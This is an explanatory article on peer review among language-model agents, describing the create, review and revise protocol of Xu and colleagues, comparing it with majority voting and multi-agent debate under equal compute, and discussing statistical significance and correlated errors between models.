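# Peer review among AI agents: how creating, reviewing and revising work, and how reliable they are

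## Academic peer review and what AI agents borrow from it

Peer review among AI agents is a way to get more accurate answers from language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Several copies of one model, or several different models, each write a solution to the same problem, criticise one another's solutions in writing, and revise their own. A vote or an editor then decides which answer to keep. Researchers began publishing such systems in 2023 and openly borrowed the outline from academic publishing.

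In academic peer review, researchers submit a finished paper, and experts in the same field each write a separate report judging it. The International Conference on Machine Learning, ICML (2026), asks its reviewers for a summary, an account of strengths and weaknesses, and questions for the authors. Reviewers also give scores, including an overall recommendation from 1 to 6 and a confidence score from 1 to 5. A confidence score of 5 means that the reviewer is certain and checked the mathematics carefully, and 1 means an educated guess. The *instruction for reviewers* from CoRL, a robot-learning conference, explains that the area chair, the conference's equivalent of an editor, uses the confidence score to decide how to weigh the review.

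The authors then reply, which at a journal usually means revising the paper and sending it back. At NeurIPS (2026), another large machine-learning conference, they may answer the reviewers but may not submit a new version during the discussion. Reviewers can disagree sharply, and NeurIPS does not require them to reach a consensus. Someone other than the reviewers decides whether to accept the paper. In its instructions to area chairs, ICML (2026) requires at least three good-quality reviews per paper and asks the chair to write a meta-review, a short text that justifies accepting or rejecting the paper based on the content of the reviews, not just their average score.

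Peer review among AI agents keeps this outline but assigns the roles differently. An academic referee has usually not tried to answer the same question as the paper, and an editor picks referees for their expertise. Among agents, every participant is both author and referee on the same problem, and the referee is often a copy of the author. *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (Motger, Oriol and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 141 studies of systems in which agents argue over answers. In 81.5% of the designs it catalogued, all agents in a discussion ran on the same underlying model.

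### Agents, and why two copies of a model disagree

Motger and colleagues give the common definition of an agent as an autonomous system, built on a language model, that reasons, plans, remembers and uses tools to pursue a goal. Most agents in the peer-review experiments are simpler. Each is one running instance of a model with its own instructions and conversation, and about 95% of the surveyed designs have no memory beyond the current exchange. Two agents can therefore be instances of the same model that differ only in the text each has received and written so far.

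They can still disagree because a language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and chance enters at every step. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains that the model outputs a set of probabilities for the next token, and the software draws one token from them. A setting called temperature controls how far the draw may stray from the most likely token. At temperature zero the software always takes the most likely token, which should make the output repeatable. In practice the output usually still varies, because a server processes many users' requests in batches, the batch size affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers, and computer arithmetic rounds differently in different orders.

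Models work through hard problems by writing out their reasoning step by step, in what is called a "chain of thought", so a different token early on can lead to a different solution. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a car park that has 3 cars in it when 2 more arrive. The model writes that there are 3 cars already, that 2 more arrive and that 3 + 2 = 5, and then gives the answer. Writing out the steps raises accuracy on problems that need several of them. It also lets a reviewer check the reasoning, whereas a peer shown only "5" could only agree or disagree.

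### Voting and self-criticism

Peer-review protocols combine two older ideas, and one of them is to exploit the disagreement. Wang and colleagues proposed asking a model the same question many times, ignoring how each attempt got to its answer, and keeping the answer that comes up most often. They named this self-consistency. If *m* attempts end in the answers $a_1, \dots, a_m$, the method returns

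$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_{a} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbf{1}[a_i = a],$$

where the bracketed term counts 1 if attempt *i* gave the answer *a* and 0 otherwise. No attempt reads any other. With 40 attempts per question, PaLM-540B, a Google model of 2022, went from 56.5% to 74.4% on GSM8K, a much-used set of grade-school word problems. Wang and colleagues also tried giving more weight to the attempts that the model itself rated as more probable. That produced 74.1%, no better than plain counting, since the model rated its attempts as about equally likely whether they were right or wrong.

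Wang and colleagues hypothesize that voting works because correct lines of reasoning tend to reach the same answer, while mistaken ones reach different answers. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of a model that is right only 30% of the time. The right answer still wins the vote if the other 70% is spread thinly over many wrong answers.

Majority voting favors the answer the model gives most often, whether or not it is right. Suppose a question has two possible answers and the model picks the right one with probability 0.6 on each independent attempt. A vote among three attempts is right with probability $0.6^3 + 3 \times 0.6^2 \times 0.4 = 0.648$, and a vote among nine with probability of about 0.73. If the model picks the right answer with probability 0.4 instead, a vote among nine is right only about 27% of the time, which is worse than asking once. The guide's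 statement that accuracy rises steadily with the number of attempts can therefore be true of a benchmark's average but not of every question in it.

The other idea is self-correction, in which a model criticises its own answer and tries again. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) used the standard three prompts, which ask the model to answer a question, review its answer for problems, and answer again using the review. Accuracy fell unless the researchers used the known correct answers to decide when the model should stop, because the models of the time could not reliably judge their own reasoning.

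That result led researchers to try other agents as critics. Xu, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models via Multi-Agent Peer Review Collaboration*, reasoned that a model which has settled on a solution has trouble finding a new line of thought by rereading it, whereas an agent that solved the problem separately can view that solution from the outside. But a second copy of the same model has the same knowledge and quite possibly the same blind spots. It differs from the first only in having taken a different random path through the problem, and only experiments can show whether that is enough to make it a useful critic.

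### Debate shares answers, peer review adds criticism

Agents can also influence one another without writing reviews. *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) presented an early version of multi-agent debate. Each agent first answers alone. The software then pastes the other agents' full solutions into each agent's conversation and asks for an updated response, and it can repeat this for any number of rounds. Despite the name, the agents don't have to take opposing sides. Du and colleagues found them rather agreeable, and got better final answers from prompts that made them more stubborn.

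One of their examples is a treasure chest with 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. That makes 140 rubies, 280 emeralds and 595 gems in all. Agent 1 treats the number of rubies as unknown, tries out some values and arrives at 225. Agent 2 gets 595. Agent 1 then receives Agent 2's working, corrects the rubies to 140, but makes a mistake with the emeralds and answers 560. It reaches 595 after another round. No one tells Agent 1 where its solution went wrong, so it has to find the difference by comparing its work with a correct solution.

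A peer-review protocol adds a review step before revision. Agent 2 would receive Agent 1's solution with an instruction to examine it step by step. It might reply that the number of rubies is known, since the problem fixes it at 175 minus 35, and rate its confidence 9 out of 10. Agent 1 would receive that review before revising. In the version by Xu and colleagues, it would also see Agent 2's solution, so it would have what a debater gets plus comments on its own work.

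Usage in the field is looser than this. Motger and colleagues found no accepted definition of multi-agent debate. Some researchers require the agents to reach a common answer, some don't, and some appoint a judge. Their own criteria exclude a single agent's self-reflection and one-way feedback without discussion. It is unclear whether one cycle of review and revision meets these criteria, because the author agent changes its solution but never argues with the reviewer. It is easier to check whether there are separate written reviews.

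### What a fair comparison requires

Du and colleagues tested debate mostly with three agents and two rounds, using the early 2023 version of ChatGPT. The table shows their results on two kinds of mathematics problems.

| Method | Arithmetic with six two-digit numbers | Grade-school word problems |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 67.0% | 77.0% |
| Majority vote among agents | 69.0% | 81.0% |
| Debate | 81.8% | 85.0% |

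The reported margins of error on the word problems are nearly 4 points either way, so debate's lead over voting there could be luck. The gap on arithmetic is too large for that. Du and colleagues also describe cases in which every agent began with a wrong answer and the group ended with the right one. Voting on the first answers could not have done this, because a vote can only select an answer that an agent has already given. These cases are probably the best reason to expect interaction between agents to help.

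The trouble is the price. By the count of Huang and colleagues, a debate of three agents over two rounds takes nine responses per question, where the majority vote that Du and colleagues compared it with took three. When Huang and colleagues gave both methods the same number of responses on GSM8K, the vote won. Peer review costs more again. If each of *n* agents writes a draft, reviews every other agent's draft separately and then revises, the total is

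$$n + n(n-1) + n = n(n+1)$$

pieces of writing. Three agents produce 12 and five produce 30. Anyone willing to pay for 12 could draw 12 independent answers instead and take a vote.

The test for every stage, from the first drafts to the final choice, is therefore whether it adds accuracy beyond what sampling more answers and taking a vote would achieve. Beating a single answer is weak evidence that reviews help. The protocol of Xu and colleagues, for example, ends in a majority vote, which could make it far more accurate than one agent even if the reviews contributed nothing. A fair comparison lets both methods generate the same number of answers or the same number of tokens. These two limits can lead to different conclusions, because a review uses tokens without being an answer, and an agent that reads its peers' solutions processes much more text than one that reads only the question.

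### Why the evidence is mostly numbers and multiple choice

Voting on answers requires a way to tell whether two answers are the same, which is easy for numbers but hard for essays. Wang and colleagues therefore restricted self-consistency to problems whose final answer comes from a fixed set. Such problems are also easy to mark, since a program can compare the last line of a solution with an answer key. All ten datasets that Xu and colleagues used have a number, a lettered option or a yes or no as the answer. Motger and colleagues found that most studies in the wider field use general knowledge, mathematics or formal reasoning, where correctness is easier to measure. For open-ended work such as legal argument or creative writing, researchers use weaker measures, often another language model's opinion.

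This choice of tasks affects what the experiments can show. On a yes-or-no question, all the mistaken agents give the same answer, so a vote among copies of a model helps only where the model is right more than half the time. Wrong answers to a word problem can scatter over many numbers, which suits voting well. Scoring with an answer key can also misjudge reviews, because it ignores reasoning. An author may reach the right option by a bad argument. If a reviewer correctly points out the flaw and the author switches to another option, the benchmark counts a sound review as harmful.

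## The three-stage protocol step by step

Xu and colleagues published their protocol in November 2023 and named its stages create, review and revise. It works with any number of agents. The main experiments used three, all instances of the same model with no special roles.

### What enters and leaves each stage

In the create stage, each agent receives only the question and instructions to solve it, explain its reasoning and give the final answer in a fixed format that a program can read. This stage produces *n* worked solutions.

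In the review stage, each agent receives its peers' solutions one at a time, with instructions to examine the reasoning step by step and comment on it. The agent can also rate its confidence in those comments from 1 to 10. It has no answer key, but it can compare each peer's solution with its own, which appears earlier in the same conversation.

In the revise stage, each agent receives the question and all the reviews of its own solution at once, with an instruction to use the other agents' solutions and feedback as additional information in its answer. It still has those solutions in its conversation from the review stage, but it never sees the reviews its peers wrote of one another's work. It also doesn't have to reply to its reviews point by point, as the author of a paper would.

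A program then counts the *n* revised answers and keeps the most common one. Xu and colleagues deliberately do not ask the agents to agree, so an agent can ignore every reviewer and keep its original answer. With three agents, any answer that two of them share becomes the team's answer, so a review can correct one agent's answer without changing the team's.

| Stage | Each agent reads | Each agent writes | Calls to the model | Calls with three agents |
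|---|---|---|---|---|
| Create | The question | A solution | *n* | 3 |
| Review | Each peer's solution in turn | A review of each | *n*(*n* − 1) | 6 |
| Revise | The reviews of its own solution | A new solution | *n* | 3 |

The 12 calls process more text than 12 independent answers would, because the later calls also read earlier solutions and reviews. As a rough estimate, if the question, each solution and each review are one unit long, and each agent keeps its whole conversation, a draft takes 2 units, one read and one written. An agent's two reviews take 4 and 6 units. Its revision takes 10, because it reads three solutions, four reviews and the question twice, then writes a new solution. That makes 22 units per agent and 66 for the team, as much text as 33 independent answers.

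Debate also uses many tokens that a count of its output would miss. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) tested 23 small models and compared three-agent, three-round debates with nine independent samples. The two methods generated almost the same number of tokens, but debate used 3.4 times as many in total because the agents kept rereading one another's work.

### Two problems worked through

Xu and colleagues illustrate the protocol with an easy question. One basket holds 10 eggs and a second holds twice as many. How many eggs are there in total? The answer is 10 + 20 = 30.

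In the create stage, agent A treats 10 as the total for both baskets. It writes *x* + 2*x* = 10, finds 3⅓ eggs in the first basket, rounds down to 3 to get a whole number of eggs, and answers 9. Agents B and C both answer 30.

In the review stage, A reads B's and C's solutions and calls both correct with confidence 10, although they contradict its own. B and C review A's solution, and neither points out that A misread the question. One judges every step logical and accurate, with confidence 9, and the other judges the reasoning mostly correct apart from the rounding, with confidence 7.

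In the revise stage, A receives these two approving reviews but changes its answer to 30. The reviews can't have prompted the change, which more likely came from the two correct solutions in its conversation, perhaps helped by its own verdict that they were correct. When the researchers left out the confidence ratings, A kept its answer of 9, and they cite this difference in favor of ratings. But one run of each kind is weak evidence, since the model's answers vary by chance.

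Two of the three drafts already had 30 as the answer, so a majority vote after the first three calls would have been right even if A had never changed its answer, and the other nine calls didn't affect the result.

A longer transcript is better evidence for the method because its three drafts all differ. The problem in it is about Elise, who has been selling 250 books for three years at $20 each. She has sold 45 this year, sold twice that many in the first year, and has 50 left. How much did she earn in the second year? She sold 250 − 50 − 90 − 45 = 65 books that year, for $1,300.

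Agent A halves the 45 instead of doubling it and gets $0. Agent C mistakes this year's 45 books for the second year's sales and answers $900. Agent B answers $1,300, though it oddly counts the 50 unsold books among this year's sales. A vote on these drafts would be a three-way tie.

B and C both tell A that it should have doubled the 45, each with confidence 10. A notices that C confused the two years, with confidence 7. But B approves C's $900 solution with confidence 10, even though B's own answer was $1,300. A and C both approve B's solution without objecting to the odd step. So five of the six reviews are right about the final answer, but two of those five miss a flaw in the reasoning.

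All three agents then answer $1,300. A works through the problem again and doubles the 45, as its reviewers advised, so the criticism may well have helped. C had received two reviews, one that mistakenly supported its answer and a less confident one that opposed it. It simply adopts $1,300, citing the correct reasoning it was given. A and C had also read B's solution, which they would have seen in a debate without any reviews.

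Xu and colleagues give a third example in which every draft is wrong. The problem requires a starting height and a ratio applied twice. One agent has the right height but applies the ratio only once, while another applies it twice to the wrong height. After the reviews, two of the three agents reach the correct answer and outvote the third. A vote on the original drafts could not have produced that answer. Chosen examples don't show how often this happens, so the case for the protocol depends on its scores over many questions.

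### The test on ten datasets

Xu and colleagues ran the protocol with three agents and one cycle of review, using gpt-3.5-turbo-0613, a June 2023 version of OpenAI's GPT-3.5. They tested it on up to 500 randomly chosen questions from each of ten datasets. Six of the datasets contain mathematics problems, two test common sense, and two contain short puzzles about a described scene or table.

The study compared peer review with four other methods, all using the same model: a single agent reasoning step by step, self-correction with a prompt drawn from Huang and colleagues, a majority vote, and the debate method of Du and colleagues, with three agents and two rounds. Smaller experiments varied the number of rounds, paired different models and removed the confidence ratings.

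The table gives the percentage of correct answers on four of the datasets. SVAMP consists of grade-school word problems like those in GSM8K, AQuA is multiple-choice algebra, and Colored Objects has questions about the colors of things on a surface. In the last row, the agents revised with their peers' reviews but without their peers' solutions.

| Method | GSM8K | SVAMP | AQuA | Colored Objects |
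|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 75.33 | 77.27 | 58.27 | 66.13 |
| Self-correction | 74.13 | 76.40 | 53.67 | 28.27 |
| Majority vote | 81.80 | 79.80 | 62.20 | 70.40 |
| Debate | 81.60 | 78.40 | 62.60 | 69.60 |
| Peer review | 83.20 | 83.60 | 65.35 | 73.20 |
| Peer review, reviews only | 82.80 | 83.30 | 64.96 | 71.60 |

Peer review beat the other four methods on all ten datasets. Xu and colleagues emphasize the contrast with self-correction, which cut accuracy on Colored Objects from 66% to 28%, while peer review raised it to 73%. But self-correction is a weak baseline, since it did worse than keeping the first answer. Voting and debate are more informative comparisons. Peer review's lead over the better of those two ranged from 0.2 points on MultiArith, an easy dataset where a single agent already scored 96%, to 3.8 points on SVAMP.

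### Could the lead be luck?

The lead on GSM8K is 1.4 points, or 7 questions out of 500. A score based on a random sample of questions has a standard error, the typical distance between the score and what the method would achieve on an unlimited supply of similar questions. For 500 questions at 82% accuracy it is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.82 \times 0.18}{500}} \approx 0.017,$$

or 1.7 points. If the two scores came from separate samples, the difference between them would have a standard error of about 2.4 points. The lead is little more than half of that, so on its own it is weak evidence that peer review is better than voting.

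That calculation is too pessimistic if both methods answered the same 500 questions, because a hard sample would lower both scores together. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends comparing such methods question by question, so that only questions exactly one method gets right count. A net lead of 7 would then pass the usual test of significance only if there were no more than about a dozen such questions, split something like 9 to 2. I expect there were many more, because the model fails a quarter of the questions on a single attempt and its answers vary between attempts.

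Small changes in wording can also move the score by as much as peer review's lead over the plain vote. In a side experiment, Xu and colleagues told all three agents that they were AI assistants good at mathematics. Peer review then scored 81.80% on GSM8K, the same as the plain vote had. On SVAMP, the change raised peer review's score from 83.60% to 84.80%. Averaging over repeated runs would remove some of this noise and, according to *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025), can let controlled experiments detect differences several times smaller.

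Taken individually, the other datasets have the same weakness. Peer review's lead over its best rival was again 7 questions on AQuA and on Colored Objects, and 19 on SVAMP. But peer review won on all ten datasets. If it and its best rival were equally good on each one, so that every comparison was a coin toss, ten straight wins would happen about once in a thousand tries. The protocol probably did outperform the other methods as the researchers ran them, but this may be only because it used more computation.

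### Did the vote have as many calls?

Xu and colleagues don't say how many reasoning chains their voting baseline used, only that it chose the most consistent answer from "several". The single agent's GSM8K score, 75.33%, doesn't match any whole number of correct answers out of 500, but it does match 1,130 out of 1,500, so they probably ran the single agent three times and averaged the results. If they also used those three runs for the vote, it had 3 calls per question and peer review had 12.

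Huang and colleagues' results suggest how much the missing calls could matter. They tested voting on all 1,319 GSM8K test questions with gpt-3.5-turbo-0301, a slightly earlier version of the model. Voting scored 82.5% with three responses, close to the 81.8% that Xu's team reported for its vote, and rose to 85.3% with six and 88.2% with nine. Debate scored 83.2% with six responses and 83.0% with nine. Peer review scored 83.2% with 12 calls, about the same as debate and 5 points below the nine-way vote.

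*More Agents Is All You Need* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) used the same model version as the peer-review test and took votes among 40 samples, close to the 33 answers that match peer review in the rough token estimate above. Voting raised accuracy on GSM8K from 73% to 85% with a basic prompt, and from 74% to 88% with a prompt asking for step-by-step reasoning. Given the error on 500 questions, the 85% is too close to peer review's 83.2% to separate the two. The 88% is a more serious challenge to peer review, and its prompt is closer to the one in the peer-review test.

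These comparisons involve different prompts, question samples and, in one case, model versions, so they aren't conclusive, but they make it doubtful that peer review would have beaten a vote with the same budget. Later tests of debate add to that doubt. *Reasoning in Token Economies* (2024) found self-consistency extremely competitive with debate under equal budgets, on a later GPT-3.5 and three open models, and debate often got worse as its budget grew. In *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, debate scored 91.2% on GSM8K, the nine-sample vote 91.0% and a single agent 87.9%. But none of these debate experiments included separate written reviews, which might help where merely exchanging answers does not.

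*PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) proposes a rule for judging multi-agent methods that takes resource use into account. A gain counts in favor of a multi-agent method only if the baseline used at least as many resources. A baseline that used no more resources and did at least as well counts against the method. Any other result leaves the question open. Of 123 published comparisons in which a multi-agent method beat a single answer, 53 showed no gain once the baseline could sample repeatedly. The peer-review result on GSM8K leaves the question open if the vote used only three calls, because peer review then beat a baseline that used fewer resources.

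The budget also matters for a theoretical reason. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proves that when all agents start with the same information, exchanging messages can't give an ideal reasoner any more information about the answer. In the egg problem, all three agents have the same question, and B knows nothing about the baskets that A doesn't. Real models are not ideal reasoners, and they often do better with more computation. They can use it for reviews or for independent attempts, and the proof doesn't establish which will work better.

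### Reviews without solutions

To separate the effect of the reviews from that of the peers' solutions, Xu and colleagues removed the review-stage conversation before revision, so that each agent received only the comments on its own work. Accuracy fell on nine of the ten datasets and stayed the same on the other. Most of the drops were tiny, such as 0.4 points (two questions) on GSM8K and one question on AQuA. The largest drop was on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, where accuracy fell from 69.8% to 67.0%, below the 68.2% of a plain vote.

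The reviews-only version still beat debate on eight datasets, tied on one and lost on StrategyQA. Xu and colleagues conclude that exchanging feedback is more effective than exchanging solutions. The result is their most direct evidence that written criticism has an effect, since the agents could no longer copy a peer's whole solution.

The separation is incomplete, however, because a good review often contains much of the solution. In the book problem, B tells A that first-year sales were 90 and that the two known years add up to 135, so A needs only one subtraction and one multiplication to reach $1,300. A reviewer that has already solved the problem can pass on its answer as criticism. The budgets also differ, since the reviews-only version still takes 12 calls, while debate takes six or nine, depending on whether the first answers count as a round. A better test would give agents comments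 that locate the error without correcting it, and compare the result with a vote that uses the same number of calls.

### How far the results still apply

The models and most of the benchmarks in this test are out of date. OpenAI shut down gpt-3.5-turbo-0613 in September 2024. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best models scored about 95% on GSM8K by early 2025. It treats four of the ten datasets Xu's team used (GSM8K, SVAMP, MultiArith and SingleEq) as saturated, meaning that models score too high for the remaining errors to tell them apart.

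Some of those errors come from the benchmarks themselves. Vendrow and colleagues found faults in at least 5% of the GSM8K questions they checked. One problem describes ten stalls of cows and then divides new cows among "the twenty stalls". Peer review and voting are tested on the same faulty questions, so the faults don't necessarily favor either method. But they leave even less room for a reviewer to improve on a strong model's answers.

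*Voting Protocols as Coordination Mechanisms for Role-Constrained Multi-Agent Tutoring Systems* (2026) describes a tutoring system that still uses this sequence of stages. Its agents propose a reply to a student, review the anonymized proposals, revise their own and vote. Each review must name one strength and one weakness of every proposal, which rules out the blanket approval that agent A received in the egg problem. The agents also vote before revising, and comparing the two votes shows how much the criticism changed their preferences. Without an answer key, the comparison can't show whether the new choice is better.

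## Creation: how different should the first drafts be?

An agent that reads a peer's solution before writing its own tends to build on it, even when it is wrong. Peer-review protocols therefore have every agent finish a draft before seeing the others. Separate drafts make it more likely that at least one is right, and they let reviewers compare answers. But if every draft contains the same mistake, a vote will confirm it, and a reviewer that made the mistake too has little reason to object.

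### Drafting before talking

In *Voting or Consensus?*, Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues (2025) measured how much separate drafting improves a team's accuracy. Each team consisted of three copies of Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta, with different expert roles. Normally the agents spoke in turn, and the later ones often just polished the first agent's answer. In a variant called All-Agents Drafting, each agent wrote its own solution before the discussion began. The researchers report that this raised accuracy on the yes-or-no questions of StrategyQA by an average of 3.3 points across seven ways of reaching a decision. But the mean accuracies they list, 58.3% and 62.8%, are 4.5 points apart, so the exact size of the gain is unclear.

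A second variant, Collective Improvement, restricted contact further. The agents drafted alone, then saw only one another's latest solutions, with no discussion. This variant, which closely resembles the debate method of Du and colleagues, gained 7.4 points.

Kaesberg and colleagues attribute the gains to more varied answers. The average similarity of the agents' final answers, where 1 is the maximum, fell from 0.888 in ordinary discussion to 0.870 with separate drafts and 0.845 with Collective Improvement. But telling agents to be critical of earlier answers lowered similarity to 0.843 and gained only 1.1 points. Variety seems to help less when it comes from an instruction to disagree than when it comes from working alone.

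The study mainly set out to compare decision rules, namely four kinds of vote and three consensus rules requiring different levels of agreement. On average, voting scored 13.2 points higher than consensus on three reasoning datasets and 2.8 points lower on three knowledge tests. Its lead on reasoning was uneven, at 26.4 points on a set of murder mysteries but only 0.2 on StrategyQA. The voting teams also talked for 3.4 rounds, compared with 1.4 for the consensus teams. The baseline was a single answer rather than a vote among independent samples.

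### Three pairs of models

Copies of one model can differ only by chance or by their instructions. Xu and colleagues also tried pairing different models, and they measured how different the drafts were with a quantity called INCON, the share of questions on which the models' answers are not all the same. For *n* models and *m* questions,

$$\text{INCON} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \Phi(p_k^1, \dots, p_k^n),$$

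where $p_k^i$ is model *i*'s answer to question *k*, and Φ is 1 if any two of the answers differ and 0 otherwise.

The experiment ran peer review with two agents on GSM8K, using two versions of GPT-3.5 and Anthropic's Claude Instant 1.2 and Claude 2.1. The table gives each model's accuracy before and after review. The capability gap is the difference between the two models' accuracies before review.

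| Pair (weaker model first) | Capability gap | INCON | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (0301) and GPT-3.5 (0613) | 2.8 | 35.4% | 72.6 → 80.0 (+7.4) | 75.4 → 77.8 (+2.4) |
| GPT-3.5 (0613) and Claude Instant 1.2 | 10.0 | 31.4% | 75.4 → 83.0 (+7.6) | 85.4 → 86.0 (+0.6) |
| Claude Instant 1.2 and Claude 2.1 | 2.2 | 15.8% | 85.4 → 86.6 (+1.2) | 87.6 → 87.4 (−0.2) |

Xu and colleagues conclude that models collaborate better when they are similar in ability and their answers differ more. The first two pairs have similar INCON, and the stronger model gained less in the pair with the wider ability gap. The first and third pairs have similar ability gaps, and both models gained less in the pair with lower INCON.

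Three pairs are weak evidence for that conclusion. If each score is based on 500 questions, the limit Xu's team set for its experiments, the stronger models' scores changed by 12, 3 and −1 questions. INCON also depends on accuracy, because two models can disagree only where at least one is wrong. It therefore can't exceed the sum of their error rates, which is 52% for the two GPT-3.5 versions and 27% for the two Claudes. The Claude pair may have gained little simply because it had fewer errors to correct.

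The weaker models' large gains are also less useful than they look. GPT-3.5 gained 7.6 points from working with Claude Instant but still finished at 83.0%, below the 85.4% that Claude Instant had scored alone. Anyone with access to both models could have skipped the review and used Claude Instant. The pair of GPT-3.5 versions is more encouraging, since both finished above the better one's starting score. But there was no control pair of two copies of the same model, so the difference between versions may not have caused the gain.

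### How many independent opinions a team contains

INCON tells us how often drafts differ. Statisticians have an older way to express how much a group's members overlap, which is to calculate how many fully independent members would carry the same information. If *n* agents' errors have an average correlation of ρ (0 if one agent's failure on a question tells you nothing about another's, 1 if they always fail together), the effective number is

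$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}.$$

*When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) derives this for repeated samples of one model. If each agent is right with probability *s*, its result, counted as 1 or 0, has variance *s*(1 − *s*). Correlation adds ρ*s*(1 − *s*) for each of the *n*(*n* − 1) ordered pairs of agents, so the number of right answers has variance *ns*(1 − *s*)[1 + (*n* − 1)ρ]. Correlation therefore multiplies the variance by the term in square brackets, and dividing *n* by that term gives the effective number.

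For eight agents with an error correlation of 0.3, the result is 8 / (1 + 7 × 0.3) = 8 / 3.1, or about 2.6. Doubling the team to sixteen raises it only to 2.9, and no team can exceed 1/ρ, which is about 3.3 here.

Copies of one model can have correlated errors even though each draws its tokens independently. If a model always solves the same 70% of the questions in a test and never solves the rest, all eight copies fail on the same questions, so ρ is 1 and the team is worth one agent. If the model had a 70% chance of solving each question, ρ would be 0 and the team would be worth eight. Real models fall between these two cases.

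Using different models helps less than one might hope, because their errors overlap. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine models from seven developers 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine were worth only 2.2 independent voters. All nine were wrong on 51 questions, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors had been independent. The majority vote scored 72.0%, and the best single model scored 71.8%. Kohli estimates that independent voters with the same error rates would have reached about 94%.

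The effective number summarizes overlap but doesn't predict how a vote will turn out. Suppose two teams, each made up of agents A, B and C, answer four questions. In the first team, A and B fail question 1, A and C fail question 2, B and C fail question 3, and nobody fails question 4. In the second team, only A fails question 1, only B fails question 2, only C fails question 3, and all three fail question 4. In both teams, every agent fails half the questions, every pair has zero correlation, and the effective number is three. If agents that fail together give the same wrong answer, a majority vote gets one question right for the first team and three for the second. An editor that always recognized a correct draft would get all four right with the first team and three with the second.

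That editor's score is the limit for any method that selects among the drafts, since even that editor fails when every draft is wrong. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models on 330 competition mathematics problems, and all of them failed the same 17 (5.2%). An estimate based on how often pairs of models failed together had predicted 2.1%. Peer review can in principle exceed the limit through revision, as in Xu's example, where all three drafts were wrong.

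### Why different models choose the same wrong answer

When two agents both get a question wrong, a vote can often still produce the right answer if their wrong answers differ, but matching wrong answers do more harm. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often wrong answers match, using multiple-choice results from two public leaderboards. On Helm, with 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

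Models from the same company, or with the same underlying architecture, agreed more. More accurate models also agreed more, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for shared origins. On Helm, their regression predicts about 13 points more agreement for two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average, and 2 points more for two models from the same company. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the models have no publicly stated connection.

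The study doesn't establish why stronger models' errors overlap more, but it offers some possible reasons. Some wrong options are closer to the truth than others, and a capable model is more likely to choose those. Weak models also make scattered mistakes on easy questions, while strong ones fail mostly on misleading questions, which may mislead other strong models in the same way. Faulty answer keys could add to the effect, since two models that both solve a question correctly will be marked wrong for the same answer if the key is wrong.

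Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found the pattern in much newer models. They asked GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to pick the better of two responses to a prompt. The three were right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, compared with 0.20 among five small open models. With errors that correlated, three models provide only as much evidence as 1.4 independent ones. Adjusting for how hard each item was for the small models barely changed the correlation among the six frontier models tested, so that kind of difficulty is probably not the whole explanation.

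The evidence on strong models is mixed. *Mo' Models, Mo' Problems* (Marjanović, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 models on science and other technical questions. The accurate models mostly solved the same questions, but accuracy was only weakly related to choosing the same wrong answers. How much two strong models overlap seems to depend on the models and the task, so it is worth measuring before building a team.

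### Mixing models or sampling the best one again

A team could get all its drafts from the best available model or from several different models. *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities* (2024) made the early case for using several. In its method, several models propose answers and another model, the aggregator, combines them into a new one. Proposals from different models consistently led to better results than proposals from a single model.

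Li, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents*, repeated the comparison using the strongest proposer as the single model. Both versions gave the same aggregator six drafts. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where a GPT-4-based judge compares responses with reference answers, the aggregator's answers won 65.7% of comparisons when all six drafts came from the best model and 59.1% when each draft came from a different model. The six models' own win rates ranged from 25% to 53%, so mixing models meant replacing good drafts with much worse ones.

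To separate the two effects, Li and colleagues tried about 70 mixtures on each of three benchmarks and fitted the final accuracy *t* as

$$t = \alpha q + \beta d + \gamma,$$

where *q* is the proposers' average accuracy and *d* a measure of how varied their drafts are, both in standard deviations. On a mathematics benchmark α was 4.7 and β was 2.8, and on a test of reading computer code they were 4.5 and 1.4. Diversity helped when quality stayed the same, but a typical step up in quality was worth more.

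Weak members can make a majority vote less accurate than the best agent alone. Suppose three agents answer a yes-or-no question and their errors are independent. If one is right 90% of the time and the other two are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right 79% of the time. If the other two are each right 85% of the time, the majority is right 95% of the time.

Tests with real models fit this fairly well. Hossain and colleagues compared a vote among the three strong models with a vote among eleven models that included the five small ones. On general tasks, where the small models were far less accurate (66% against 92%), the three-model vote was more accurate, 93.3% to 91.5%. On a safety dataset, where the two groups were closer (65% against 71%), the eleven-model vote was more accurate, 71.3% to 68.0%. Each difference is only 7 to 10 items, so the reversal is suggestive at best.

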